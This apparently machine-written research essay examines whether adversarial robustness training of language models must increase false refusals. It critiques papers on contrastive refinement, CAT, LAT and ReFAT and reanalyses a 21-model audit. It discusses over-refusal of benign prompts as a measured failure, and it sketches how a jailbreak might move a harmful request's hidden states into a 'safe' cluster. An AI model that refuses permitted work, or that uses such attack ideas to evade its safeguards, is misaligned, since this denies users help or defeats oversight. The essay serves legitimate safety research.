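The paper also offers a proof that pushing the hidden states apart must reduce the gradient similarity, but the proof is flawed. It shows that the similarity is at most a certain quantity, and that this quantity is at least the overlap between the hidden states. These two bounds don't imply the proof's conclusion that the similarity is at most the overlap. The case for the mechanism therefore rests on the measurement.

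The table compares refusal training alone, refusal training with look-alikes added, and refusal training after the contrastive stage. The last column is the percentage of responses that a judge model considered safe, measured on 938 harmful prompts.

| Model | Training | XSTest answered (%) | OR-Bench answered (%) | PHTest answered (%) | Safe responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Refusal training | 73 | 72 | 75 | 72 |
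| | Look-alikes added | 75 | 69 | 75 | 77 |
| | Contrastive stage first | 98 | 83 or 93 | 86 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Refusal training | 66 | 34 | 80 | 95 |
| | Look-alikes added | 74 | 53 | 83 | 95 |
| | Contrastive stage first | 93 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 79 | 59 | 85 | 93 |
| | Look-alikes added | 84 | 59 | 85 | 91 |
| | Contrastive stage first | 93 | 85 | 90 | 91 |

PHTest is another automatically generated set of look-alikes. Lu and colleagues print two different OR-Bench figures for the smallest model in the same configuration.

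XSTest is a poor test because its prompts were used in the contrastive training stage, but the gains on OR-Bench and PHTest are also large. The drops of one and two points in safe responses on the larger models could be due to chance. Those models also lost some quality, with a judge preferring their answers to those of the model with refusal training alone about 46% of the time.

The harmful prompts used to test these models came from fixed sets of plain requests. None were tuned to the trained model or generated by a search attack such as GCG or PAIR. The models also had no adversarial training. Contrastive refinement is a promising remedy for the false refusals that ordinary refusal training causes, but its effect on robustness is therefore unknown.

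The contrastive stage could plausibly make a model easier to jailbreak. The successful attacks that Yu and colleagues studied made the hidden states of harmful requests more like those of harmless ones. If a model has learned to treat harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as a separate, safe group, an attacker may only need to move a harmful request into that group. Running the contrastive stage before CAT or LAT would show whether adversarial training prevents such attacks and whether the lower rate of false refusals remains.

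### Must a more robust model refuse more harmless prompts?

Some researchers expect a trade-off because a robust model has to refuse a region of inputs around each harmful request. If a benign prompt lies in that region, the model can't both answer it and resist every attack there. Xhonneux and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work on such trade-offs in image models.

How far this argument applies depends on the region. CAT's region is so small that it normally contains no other prompt, so CAT's objective doesn't require the model to refuse any benign prompt. R2D2's attacker can add any suffix, and some suffixes make a harmful request harmless, for example by asking only why the act is illegal. R2D2's region therefore contains benign prompts, though few resemble XSTest's questions. The conflict could be most direct in LAT and ReFAT, because if a perturbation gives a harmful request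 the same hidden states as a benign prompt, the later layers can't refuse one and answer the other.

For CAT, the argument has to rely on generalisation instead. A model can resist reworded requests only if its refusals spread well beyond the region it trained on, and they may then spread to harmless look-alikes too. Lu and colleagues found signs that harmful requests and look-alikes overlap inside models after refusal training. When they sorted the hidden states of XSTest's prompts into two groups without using the labels, the groups matched the true labels for fewer than 76% of prompts at every layer. A classifier trained on the labels might do much better, though, and the contrastive stage greatly reduced the spread of refusals to look-alikes. The overlap therefore seems to depend on training at least as much as on the prompts themselves.

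The other position is that false refusals come mainly from poor training data and loss functions. Xhonneux and colleagues expect better hyperparameters alone to improve the trade-off considerably. Their results for Phi-3-Mini offer some support. The CAPO version refused fewer harmless commands than the CAT version and resisted PAIR better, so CAT's additional false refusals weren't necessary for resisting PAIR on that model. However, the CAPO version was more vulnerable to examples of compliance in the prompt.

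I find the second position more convincing for the false refusals measured so far, because changes in training affected their rate so much. But a small trade-off could remain even with excellent data, and the experiments above are too limited to detect it.

### What can a comparison of 21 models show?

A large audit published in 2026, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, appears to support the second position. It measured how often 21 open-weight models refused benign prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). The audit concludes that a model's refusal rate is essentially useless for predicting its vulnerability to adversarial inputs.

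The near-zero correlation depends heavily on one model. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Across the 22 models in the audit's full table, the correlation between these two rates is −0.02 with Airavata and −0.38 without it. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of outliers, is about −0.3 for all 22. With so few models, neither −0.38 nor −0.3 is clearly different from zero, but both are compatible with a moderate trade-off. The published figure is too, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.46 to 0.41.

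The measure of harmful compliance is also noisy. Scores from the audit's two judge models had a correlation of 0.990 for false refusals but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Noise of this kind tends to pull a correlation toward zero.

More importantly, the audit didn't measure robustness to jailbreaks, because its harmful prompts came from fixed benchmarks rather than from an attacker searching for a weakness. Qwen2.5 32B refused 0.17% of OR-Bench's benign prompts and gave no unsafe answers to the harmful ones. But in Dékány and colleagues' tests, at least one attack succeeded against the undefended model on every request.

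Even a perfect measure of robustness would leave a deeper problem, because the models differ in their pretraining, data and developers as well as in how strongly they refuse. Suppose four models undergo the same adversarial training:

| Model | Benign prompts refused, before → after (%) | Attack success rate, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 17 | 10 → 4 |
| B | 2 → 17 | 50 → 20 |
| C | 20 → 35 | 10 → 4 |
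| D | 20 → 35 | 50 → 20 |

The correlation between the two rates is exactly zero both before and after training, even though training made every model more robust and raised its refusal rate on benign prompts by 15 percentage points. A strong correlation would be just as inconclusive, because it could reflect differences between developers rather than an unavoidable cost.

Comparing successive versions of one model is more informative. Llama 3 8B refused 11.1% of OR-Bench's benign prompts and Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.7%, while unsafe answers stayed below 0.5% for both. Meta evidently cut false refusals by two-thirds with no detectable loss of safety on plain requests. However, the two versions differ in more than their refusal training, and the audit doesn't show whether the newer one is easier to jailbreak.

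To determine whether adversarial training has to increase false refusals, researchers would need to train one base model at several attack strengths, keep everything else fixed, and measure each version's false refusal rate and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. They could then repeat the series with better benign data or a contrastive stage. If false refusals still rose with robustness by about the same amount, the trade-off would look unavoidable. If the rise mostly disappeared, it would be a result of how developers currently train these models.
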